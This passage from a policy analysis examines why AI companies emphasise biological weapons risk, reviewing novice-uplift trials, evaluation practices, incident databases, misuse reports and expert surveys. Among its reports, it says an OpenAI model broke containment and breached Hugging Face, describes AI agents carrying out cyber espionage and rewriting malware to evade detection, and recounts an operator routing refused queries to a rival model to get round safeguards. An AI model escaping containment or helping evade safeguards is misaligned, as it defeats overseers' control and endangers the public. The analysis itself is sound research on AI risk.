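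The reply is weaker when a company takes a danger seriously only if it can be measured. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI's policy applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. A danger outside the tracked categories has no threshold that automatically delays a release. OpenAI's research categories partly meet this objection, because the company commits to improving the tests for them and some findings can lead to extra safeguards. However, persuasion is neither a tracked category nor a research category.

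A precise score can also hide uncertainty about the danger. Biology has better tests than most subjects, but *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that biosecurity specialists disagree substantially about how much risk AI adds. Experts who grade a model's answers do not observe what a person would do with them.

The advantage of good tests may shrink as models improve. Frameworks have mostly relied on showing that a model lacks a capability, and Painter warned that testers were running out of tasks hard enough to show this. If they do run out, companies would have to rely more on monitoring, usage records and incident reports, including in biology. OpenAI already recommends monitoring for manipulation, and if biology comes to need it too, it will be harder to justify favoring dangers that companies can test before release.

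## Experiments on whether AI helps novices misuse biology

The experiments most directly relevant to the novice scenario randomly assign people to use either a chatbot or only the internet. The first appeared in January 2024, after the White House commitments, the first safety framework and Biden's order were in place. These experiments therefore cannot explain how biological weapons got onto the agenda, but they can show whether the early worry was well founded and whether companies and governments changed course when results came in.

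### Planning trials in 2023 and 2024

The earliest study with human participants was an MIT classroom exercise in June 2023. Three groups of three or four students with no scientific training asked chatbots for help in causing a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had named four possible pathogens and outlined how someone might make them. Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* that language models would make such agents "widely accessible as soon as they are credibly identified". Critics later questioned the funding of this and other papers. Kevin Esvelt, a co-author, had made a similar argument about trained scientists in 2022, and the exercise extended it to amateurs. The exercise had no comparison group. It also involved no laboratory work, so it could not show whether an amateur could have used the advice.

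In RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) divided 45 people with varying knowledge of biology and language models into 15 teams. They randomly assigned each team to plan an attack with the internet alone, or with the internet and a language model from summer 2023. Plans made with a model were not significantly more viable (P = 0.64). If the models had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference in viability at least as large as the one observed about 64% of the time. Participants reported that the models refused some requests and answered others vaguely or wrongly, so the result applies to models with their safeguards in place.

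OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people at student level. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone worked alone for up to five hours on written tasks, and the graders did not know who had used the model. GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale among the experts and by 0.25 among the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, and OpenAI acknowledged that a trial of this size could detect only very large effects.

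OpenAI gave the experts a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary one. The experts' bigger gain therefore does not show that experts benefit more from AI. The company also noticed that participants found sensitive information online more easily than it had expected, which left the model less to add.

The two trials had similar results, but their organisers described them differently. RAND announced that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor, while OpenAI wrote of "at most a mild uplift" and called for more research. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Walsh (2024) argued that both conclusions may go beyond the results. RAND had studied only the ability to write a plan, and who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether the team had a model.

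### One contractor in three studies

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, the review that Cohere cites in its policy, includes another comparison with the internet, in which Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 in 2024. Anthropic did not publish the number of participants or say clearly whether the gain was statistically significant. The reviewers concluded that the available evidence did not support popular concerns about AI and biological weapons. In January 2024, the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology had also concluded that language models did not significantly increase the risk at that time.

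The reviewers noticed that Gryphon Scientific had taken part in most of the studies. Their table lists the firm in all three that used an internet comparison, which were run by RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic. In OpenAI's trial, Gryphon wrote the tasks, designed the scoring rubrics and supplied the first grader. If the firm misjudged what makes a plan workable, the same mistake could have affected all three results, so the studies support one another less than three independent studies would.

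There is little sign, though, that Gryphon's involvement made the results more alarming. Its head, Casagrande, had been warning officials about the models since 2023, but neither of the two trials with full results found a significant effect.

### The tests behind the 2025 safeguards

By early 2025 the models had improved considerably. That spring SecureBio introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions, often with images, about how to solve problems in virology experiments. SecureBio chose questions whose answers are hard to find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

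According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the test's creators were shocked when OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of the virologists. They had designed the questions to require the tacit knowledge that sceptics thought a novice would lack. Jasper Götting of SecureBio came to suspect that people call some knowledge "tacit" because they need years of experience to connect and remember so many scattered details. A language model can keep track of those details without that experience. This explanation would not apply to manual skills, such as keeping a sample sterile, which a written test cannot measure.

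In Anthropic's planning trials, some participants used Claude without its safeguards, while others had only the internet. Plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than the internet-only group's and had substantially fewer critical failures. These trials gave the first strong sign that a model could improve a non-expert's plan.

The company's laboratory evidence was much more limited. In a 2024 pilot, eight people attempted basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well, which left little room for a model to help. The pilot suggested that beginners may find simple laboratory work easier than sceptics had assumed.

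In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which include software that monitors conversations and blocks a narrow class of harmful information. It added them because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would substantially help people with a basic scientific education. This meant the company would add protections unless tests showed they were unnecessary. In July OpenAI gave ChatGPT Agent its "High" rating.

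Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined biological testing at eight companies that June in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025). Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had already reached or passed human expert level on most public sets. Four of the companies, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had released no information about any biological tests.

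Companies described most of their other tests too briefly for outsiders to judge them. Anthropic set one threshold for its planning trial at five times the score of people with only the internet. It put that score at 25%, which made the threshold 125%, but did not explain whether a plan could score above 100%. Ho and Berg accepted that some secrecy protects the public, but doubted that this could explain omitting details as harmless as the range of possible scores.

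Ho and Berg nevertheless thought Anthropic's decision was largely justified. A model that fails a basic knowledge test probably cannot help much with a weapon, but one that passes might. Once models passed, the results were no longer evidence of safety, though they were not strong evidence of danger either. Anyone who wants strong evidence of danger before requiring safeguards will disagree with the decision, even if they accept Ho and Berg's analysis of the tests.

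### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A much larger laboratory trial began in June 2025, the month after Anthropic's decision. The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026).

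Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions or human guidance. Three core tasks represented the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the participants with language models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of those without (6.6%).

The secondary results were a little more favourable to the models. In the cell culture task, which involved keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The difference was not quite statistically significant overall, but it was among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. The model group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

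Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Those who had language models thought less of them by the end, while those who didn't became more convinced that a model would have helped.

The trial partly supports both sides of the older dispute about laboratory skill. More than half of the people with only the internet learned to grow cells, which experts had expected beginners to find hard without a teacher. But almost nobody completed the whole sequence, even though the trial provided the building, equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain. Participants also worked on the three tasks separately and never had to combine them into one project, so completing all three is still well short of making a weapon.

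### What the trial could have missed

Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in completing the core sequence, but so few participants in either group succeeded that chance could easily have hidden a real benefit from the models. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without a model and 40% with one. Even the forecasters and specialists surveyed by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* predicted rates of 12% and 27%.

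A trial of this size can easily miss a real effect. In the internet group, 5 of 76 people succeeded, or 6.6%. If a model doubled the odds of success from 5:71 to 10:71, the success rate would rise to about 12%. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial like theirs would detect an effect of that size only 36% of the time. If a model tripled the odds, raising the success rate to about 17%, the trial would still miss the effect more than a quarter of the time.

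For the core sequence, the confidence interval is compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter of the internet group's or raising it to 2.6 times that group's. A policymaker could reasonably conclude that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but not that the models were harmless.

The researchers also combined the results of all five tasks to get a more precise estimate, which was that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the test they had registered in advance, but it is still useful evidence against a very large effect.

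### Errors in the models' advice

Many people took the trial as proof that practical skill was the real obstacle. In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and RAND used the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to challenge that view. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focuses on a choice of materials that participants had to make before starting one of the core tasks. The choice required analysis at a computer, where a language model should have been most useful.

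The original study counted 56 of the 60 people in the model group who got that far as having chosen correctly, but many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had started the practical work with an approach that could succeed. The 12 people who finished the task were 41% of that smaller group, about twice the 21% success rate based on the original count. The lower rate had made poor laboratory technique look like the main problem.

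Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the important mistakes and handled badly worded questions better. This makes it more likely that a new trial would find a larger effect, but doesn't prove that it would, because nobody tested the corrected advice in a laboratory and some participants who chose the wrong materials might have failed anyway.

### Other studies in 2026

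Language models already clearly help novices on tasks that people can do entirely at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study by Scale AI and SecureBio, reports that novices with language models had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly compared with novices who had only the internet. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with the models. The exception was a virology test with long written answers, on which the two groups scored about the same.

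Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights ran the largest planning trial. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 527 non-experts who planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used only public tools, some had a model from the start, and others wrote a plan without a model and revised it with one the next day. The researchers counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the scoring range, and appeared in both new and revised plans.

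Biology showed the least improvement of the four weapon types. The study found material uplift only for radiological weapons. Only half of the company policies in METR's comparison name these weapons. By the lowest of the study's average estimates, a radiological plan written with the model had a 21% chance of causing mass casualties, compared with 2.6% for a biological one. After changes to the model's training and filters, new tests found no material uplift.

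This does not mean that companies should swap biology for radiological weapons. Gupta and colleagues set the threshold for mass casualties at 100 people, and radioactive material cannot spread from person to person as a virus can. They also tested only one unreleased model, using a strict rule that makes a finding of no uplift more likely, so their biology result does not refute Anthropic's. Still, their study is some evidence against the idea that companies emphasise biology because tests show that models help most with it, and the emphasis depends much more on how bad a successful attack would be.

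A trial's result can also depend on what the AI is compared with. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the AI developer Reflection, describes a small planning trial in which novices used either the company's new model or a rival, Kimi K3. The result was not statistically significant. Because the trial compared the models only with each other, even a large and precise version could not show how much either one adds to what novices can do with the internet. It therefore would not rule out the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warned about. Reflection used the trial as one of several inputs and has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

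Other researchers have tested AI agents that carry out tasks themselves, with less need for a skilled user. A September 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, describes agents that beat the median human expert at computer-based tasks in DNA design and laboratory automation. Lee, Worland and colleagues at RAND found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026) that agents could make initial use of specialised biological tools, and warned that this could reduce the expertise needed to use them. If agents become good at using these tools, concerns about novices with chatbots and about experts with biological design tools will start to merge.

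Trials with people have mostly left out experienced biologists, although most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about sophisticated actors, such as a disgruntled virologist, than about novices. Experienced biologists already have the manual skills that the participants in the laboratory trial lacked, so even modest help with planning might matter more to them than to novices. But they are harder to recruit, and success in new research is harder to define than success in a standard procedure, so the best laboratory evidence is about novices.

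### Safeguards before proof

Luca Righetti, one of the laboratory trial's senior authors, argued in a post published by METR (2026) that companies should act before there is proof of danger. Four people had worked on the trial for more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Companies usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Good safeguards can take months to build, so a company that waits for a trial to find danger before starting on them will not have them ready when the result arrives.

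Righetti did not think this excused companies from doing the trials. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, between the estimated costs of two leading biology question sets, and adding another model is cheap once the participants are in place. He proposed running a trial about every six months to check whether the quicker tests predict anything useful. He considered that delay tolerable only when a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release. A company cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so the argument for caution is stronger for open models.

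The models' rapid progress is also a reason to act early. The models tested in each trial are out of date by the time the results appear. RAND's teams used models from summer 2023, and Hong and colleagues published their results six months after their trial ended. But with this argument alone, a company could dismiss any reassuring result, because a newer model will always exist. The argument is more convincing when someone checks whether newer models have overcome the specific problems that held back the earlier ones, as Rodriguez and colleagues did.

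Companies became more confident about the danger even though the laboratory trial found no significant effect on its main measure. In December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same level of protection as Opus 4. It had protected Opus 4 as a precaution, but for Opus 4.6 it cited the model's "demonstrated capabilities". The model had shown these capabilities in tests, and Anthropic said it was still not sure how uplift in an evaluation translates into the real world. Anthropic also judged that the model did not need the next level of safeguards, which the company had not yet fully defined.

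A precautionary policy needs a way to respond to reassuring results as well as worrying ones. METR's post urges companies to think in advance about which results would trigger safeguards. Companies could also say which results would let them relax those safeguards, such as two large trials in which current models had no meaningful effect. Otherwise biology would keep its place on safety agendas whatever the experiments found, as path dependence predicts.

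### Policy steps and the evidence at the time

In 2023, biological weapons were on the agenda before the evidence arrived. The evidence did little to change the agenda in 2024, when governments continued to name biological weapons after two trials had found no significant effect. It mattered more in 2025, when Anthropic added stronger safeguards only after a new model did much better in its tests than Claude 3 Opus, which had not met the threshold for them. The experiments seem to have influenced how strongly companies protected their models against biological misuse more than whether they listed it as a risk.

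| Date | Policy step | Evidence about novices at the time |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Companies promise the White House that they will test for biological risk | Experts' questions to models and a classroom exercise, with no randomised comparison with the internet |
| October 2023 | Biden's order requires companies to report tests related to biological weapons | Still no published randomised comparison |
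| May 2024 | Ministers in Seoul name help with biological weapons as a severe risk | Two randomised planning trials with no significant difference, and a brief company report of "minor uplift" |
| May 2025 | Anthropic adds stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 | Models beat most virologists on a written test; large gains in planning trials; no uplift in an eight-person laboratory pilot |
| July 2025 | OpenAI classes ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology, and the European code makes CBRN a compulsory risk | The same, with the 153-person laboratory trial under way |
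| September 2025 | California's SB 53 covers expert-level help with CBRN weapons | The laboratory trial has ended, but its results are unpublished |
| February 2026 | Anthropic keeps the safeguards for Claude Opus 4.6, citing "demonstrated capabilities" | No significant difference in completing the laboratory trial's core tasks with mid-2025 models; large gains on computer-based tasks |
| June 2026 | Trump's order on frontier models covers cyber capabilities and leaves out biology | No newer laboratory trial of comparable size |

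## Recorded harms and expert surveys

Laboratory trials test whether a feared harm could happen. Records of past harm and expert surveys offer two checks from outside the testing programme. Most recorded harms involve fraud or faked media, and few involve biological weapons. Experts rank biological weapons high or low depending on how the question is asked. Neither check can settle what companies should test for, since records cannot include disasters that have not yet happened.

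### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about AI systems that caused harm or nearly did. It added 466 cases in the year to July 2026, going by the entry numbers in *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) and its later editions. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorted the newest 148 cases into ten groups.

| Type of harm | Cases added, May to July 2026 |
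|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 |
| Political and civic influence operations | 25 |
| False citations and other errors in court filings, journalism and official documents | 19 |
| Robotaxis, robots and other physical systems | 18 |
| Sexual deepfakes and other synthetic sexual abuse | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, delusions, violence or harm to minors | 11 |
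| Cyberattacks, and AI agents acting on accounts or systems | 11 |
| Policing, targeting and other public-sector decisions | 8 |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 |

Fraud was already prominent before this batch. In the *AI Incident Roundup* of February 2026, Atherton called fraud with deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) "a default business model". The news site Cybernews counted 346 cases from 2025, of which 179 involved deepfakes (TechRound, 2026).

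No group covers biological weapons. The cases closest to a request for weapons help are in the chatbot group, which includes allegations that people consulted ChatGPT before a mass shooting at Florida State University and a stabbing at a school in Finland. Both attacks were far smaller than the harms that most safety frameworks address.

The counts are a poor guide to how common each harm is. Fourteen of the 25 influence operations concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of faked election videos there and then searched the local press for earlier ones. Without those 14, there would be as many influence operations as cyberattacks. Each case also counts once, whatever its size. One entry covers a woman in Ontario who lost $14,000 to a fake celebrity promotion, and another covers an investment scam network that used 15,500 web domains. Some cases are years old, such as a wrongful arrest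 in Maryland in 2021 that followed a facial recognition match.

The AI Incident Database (2026) describes its entries as a snapshot of public reporting and a fraction of what happens. Some harms make the news more easily than others. A rejected job applicant, for example, may never learn that software scored the application, while a faked video of a prime minister is made to be seen. Finding only five cases about jobs, prices and profiling is therefore weak evidence that such harm is rare.

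Other databases have the same problem on a larger scale. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists about 19,300 incidents and hazards drawn from news articles. That total has grown, but incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, so part of the growth may reflect more coverage. MIT publishes a classification of the AI Incident Database in which about half of the cases are labelled intentional, though a language model did the labelling.

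### Misuse that companies detect

AI companies can see attempts at misuse that never reach the press. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and the copying of its models. The company picked the most notable cases and says they aren't typical, so case counts can't be compared across areas.

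Six cases concern conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four of them, people who already had the hardware and expertise used Claude to write software or proposals for weapons systems. The group in Yemen test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. Alongside the report, Anthropic published new tests of its models' ability to help with such weapons. Most safety frameworks omit conventional weapons, so testing for them followed evidence of misuse, as the severity explanation predicts.

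Unlike the novice scenario, the five biology cases involved working scientists, several with links to state programmes. They used Claude for research on viruses or toxins that could serve either medicine or weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. Most had hidden their location because the company does not offer its service in their countries. Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

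Anthropic designed its biology filters mainly to keep novices from getting information about known weapons. The filters worked well against one researcher, who could get help with high-risk virus research only from the company's weakest models. In the two toxin cases, the filters let most of the work through by design, because the same research might produce a painkiller. Another operator ran a service that sent any question Claude would refuse to a competitor's model, and one company's safeguards are less effective when customers can switch so easily.

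These cases support the biosecurity experts who worried more about skilled professionals than about amateurs. However, Anthropic was looking for notable cases, and an amateur whom the filter stops at the first question gives it little to report. The biosecurity specialist David Stiefel, writing in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, warned against dismissing the findings or overreacting to them. He took them as proof that people are trying to use AI for risky and potentially harmful biology, but not as proof that a catastrophe is near. Anthropic also does not treat them as a sign of an imminent attack.

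Even the companies' reports leave large gaps on the most common harms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of scientists, calls scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery well documented but finds little systematic data on how often they occur or how much damage they do. It says AI is being used for manipulation, but not yet widely.

### Cyber offence since 2018

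Cyber offence is the best test of whether an early scenario can predict a real harm. In 2018, when nobody had publicly documented a cyberattack that used AI, Brundage and colleagues predicted that software would take over attackers' skilled work.

In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and it described the operation that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Within a year, Anthropic had found spies, criminals and lone political activists working the same way. In most of the operations it published, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. A suspected Russian espionage group had AI agents rewrite its malware whenever security products recognised it. In one theft of login credentials from more than 40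 organisations, agents did nearly all the work in about 34 hours.

Anthropic concluded that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored teams and individuals, which is close to what the 2018 survey had predicted. Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The most dangerous users stood out for how well they organised AI systems to work together, and no longer for their technical skill. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of the accounts had used AI to write malware.

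Models have also caused trouble without a human attacker. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (July 2026) mentioned that an OpenAI model had broken containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident involved both cyber offence and loss of control, which company policies usually treat as separate risks.

The financial damage is harder to attribute to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* cites FBI figures for reported losses from cyber-enabled crime, which rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. These totals include crimes that did not involve AI.

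Early testing may have helped people prepare for the strongest models. Anthropic built safeguards into Claude Fable and Claude Mythos that greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber work, and it found no malicious cyber activity on either. The attackers it caught had used the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. This is what one would expect if the safeguards worked, but some attackers may have escaped notice, and Fable and Mythos had been available for less time.

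The attacks still happened, with models that Anthropic had judged safe to release. The company's policy had set no threshold for cyber operations. Anthropic caught the attackers by monitoring accounts after release, in some cases after they had taken the data. Cyber misuse was on the list in 2018 and has been in every major policy since 2023, which seems to have given companies the staff and the habit of looking for it. There is much less evidence that this protected the hospitals, airlines and ministries that were attacked.

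The accuracy of the cyber prediction only modestly supports the biological one. The 2018 survey that made the cyber prediction had no biological scenario, so its track record covers a different set of threats. Cyberattacks also happen every day, which let researchers watch AI's role grow from phishing messages to whole operations. Biological attacks are too rare to provide a similar series of small cases, and the first clear evidence could be a very large attack.

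### What experts and the public worry about

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the best-known survey of AI researchers, which asked about eleven scenarios. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the share of the 1,345 respondents who thought each scenario deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern over the next thirty years. The spread of false information, such as deepfakes, came first at 86%, followed by the manipulation of public opinion at 79%. Dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, scored 73%, as did authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people.

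By this measure, company policies have the order nearly backwards, since few of them name manipulation. But the survey report notes that respondents may have been concerned about a scenario because it was likely, because it would be disastrous, or both. False information was already spreading in 2023, so someone could rate it a substantial concern and still believe that an engineered virus would be far worse.

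The survey also asked about human extinction, and some participants objected. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the machine learning researcher Tim van Erven regretted taking part because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction and drew attention away from more urgent problems. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that at least one survey should find out whether researchers are concerned about extinction.

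For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked 4,260 researchers in summer 2024 what one thing most worried them about AI. The researchers replied in their own words, which avoided the problem of suggesting answers. No worry dominated, with malicious use named by 10.6%, misuse in the sense of incorrect or inappropriate use by 9.9%, misinformation by 8.8% and the effect on jobs by 7.1%. Only 3.4% named existential risk.

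That last figure understates concern about catastrophe a little, because O'Donovan and colleagues counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%) and advanced AI (2.0%) separately. They also had no category for biological weapons, so they probably counted anyone who mentioned them under malicious use. Fraud, the largest group in the newest incident records, was the main worry of only 0.9%. Asking only about people's greatest worry tends to miss harms that many would rank third or fourth.

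Members of the public give answers closer to the incident records. O'Donovan and colleagues compared responses to a separate multiple-choice question with a 2023 survey of the British public, and both groups picked disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime as the leading harms. In an American survey, *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), almost 40% of respondents were extremely concerned that faked photographs and audio could be used to manipulate an election. Scams using AI-generated calls or messages to obtain personal information came second.

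Experts come closer to the company lists when researchers ask them about severity. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over the next five years for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study partly funded by an Australian bank. They then saw one another's reasons and revised their answers. Five risks had almost identical average severity ratings on a five-point scale.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
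|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities of AI systems | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

When all the experts chose their three main concerns from the full list, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, the highest share for any risk, and 23.5% included the centralisation of power. Of all the survey results, this one most strongly supports the view that companies test for weapons and cyberattacks because those risks are severe. It also counts against severity as a full explanation, because the experts rated the centralisation of power and competition between developers about as highly, and the policies mostly omit both.

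The percentages call for caution, partly because the study set very different thresholds for a catastrophe: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or equally serious damage to something intangible, such as democracy. At the 2025 rate, the cyber-enabled crime losses that Americans report to the FBI would pass $100 billion in five years without any single disaster. The experts also rated severity only for risks in their own fields, which may have pushed the numbers up. They gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with practical precautions. The researchers present the results as a summary of beliefs, not as calibrated frequencies.

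Forecasters who answer more tightly defined questions rank threats differently. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%, and the median member of the public at 35%. The panel most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower, alongside transport accidents. Few company policies would cover an infrastructure error without an attacker.

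Between June and October 2022, 169 experts and forecasters took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that both groups thought biological risks less likely to cause a catastrophe or extinction than either AI or nuclear weapons. They were judging all human-made biological risks, before ChatGPT existed, so their ranking is weak evidence about the risks from chatbots. But it does show that people who estimate such risks had not already reached a consensus on the priority biology received a year later.

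### The expected cost of a rare epidemic

An improbable but enormous danger is hard to assess from incident records or surveys of concern. One way to compare it with everyday harm is to multiply the chance of the disaster by the number of people it would kill. The result, the expected number of deaths, is an average over many possible years, most of them without a disaster.

The most useful probabilities come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. In this 2025 study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters estimated the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on SecureBio's troubleshooting test.

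If an epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, an annual probability of 0.3% would mean 300 expected deaths a year and 1.5% would mean 1,500, so the AI capability adds 1,200. To match that increase, the 466 cases added to the AI Incident Database in a year would have to involve an average of about 2.6 deaths each, and most involve none. The added risk of an epidemic that has never happened can therefore exceed a year of recorded incidents in expected deaths.

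Deaths are the wrong measure for fraud, however, and 100,000 deaths is only the minimum for an epidemic to be counted. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives a central estimate of 2.5 million deaths for an epidemic started by a lone attacker, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. It also equates 12,000 expected deaths with about $100 billion, or roughly $8.3 million per death, which allows deaths to be compared with fraud losses. The table applies these values to the experts' estimate of 1.2 percentage points of added risk, and to risks ten and a hundred times smaller.

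| Added risk per year | Epidemic kills 100,000 | Epidemic kills 2.5 million | Epidemic kills 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 percentage points | 1,200 deaths ($10 billion) | 30,000 deaths ($250 billion) | 120,000 deaths ($1 trillion) |
| 0.12 points | 120 deaths ($1 billion) | 3,000 deaths ($25 billion) | 12,000 deaths ($100 billion) |
| 0.012 points | 12 deaths ($100 million) | 300 deaths ($2.5 billion) | 1,200 deaths ($10 billion) |

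For comparison, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel expected Americans to report $46 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses quickly, a difference of about $24 billion a year in one country. If faster AI adds the full 1.2 points of risk that the experts estimated, and the epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, its expected cost is ten times that of the added crime. If the added risk is a tenth as large, the two costs are about equal, and if it is a hundredth as large, the crime costs ten times as much. People who agree on every other number can therefore still disagree about which harm is larger, because nobody can measure the added risk.

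The 1.2-point figure is uncertain because the same kinds of people have underestimated how soon AI would reach high test scores and overestimated what those scores would let people do. Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists on a test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. In the laboratory trial, forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI, which suggests that 1.5% may be too high.

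Righetti built a separate estimate from the number of people with relevant training, the share who might attempt an attack, and the chance that it would succeed and spread. If AI could coach people through both laboratory work and planning, he put the yearly chance of such an epidemic at about 1%, up from 0.15%. Expected deaths rose from 2,000 a year to 14,000, but his range for the higher figure ran from 1,200 to 305,000. Eleven reviewers gave a median of 8,000. They all filled in the same model, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

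Waiting for better data would not help much. If the yearly risk of such an epidemic were 1.5%, there would be an 86% chance of a decade without one. If the risk were 0.3%, the chance would be 97%. A decade without an epidemic would therefore hardly distinguish between the two risks, although one is five times the other. This is why the lack of biological attacks in the incident records is weak evidence against testing for them.

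Grey and Segerie also describe the argument that extreme risks should take priority because humanity cannot learn from a catastrophe it does not survive. The argument is strong for extinction or permanent loss of control. It is weaker for an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, because governments could still change their rules afterwards.

Expected deaths measure the size of a danger, but a company or government also has to estimate what another million dollars or another tester would achieve. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts how much safeguards would reduce the risk. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly epidemic risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if companies protected their models against users who bypass safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and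 orders. If each epidemic killed 100,000 people, the two measures together would prevent an expected 850 deaths a year. AI companies control only the first measure, and the United States has let its framework for the second lapse.

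## Risks that received less attention

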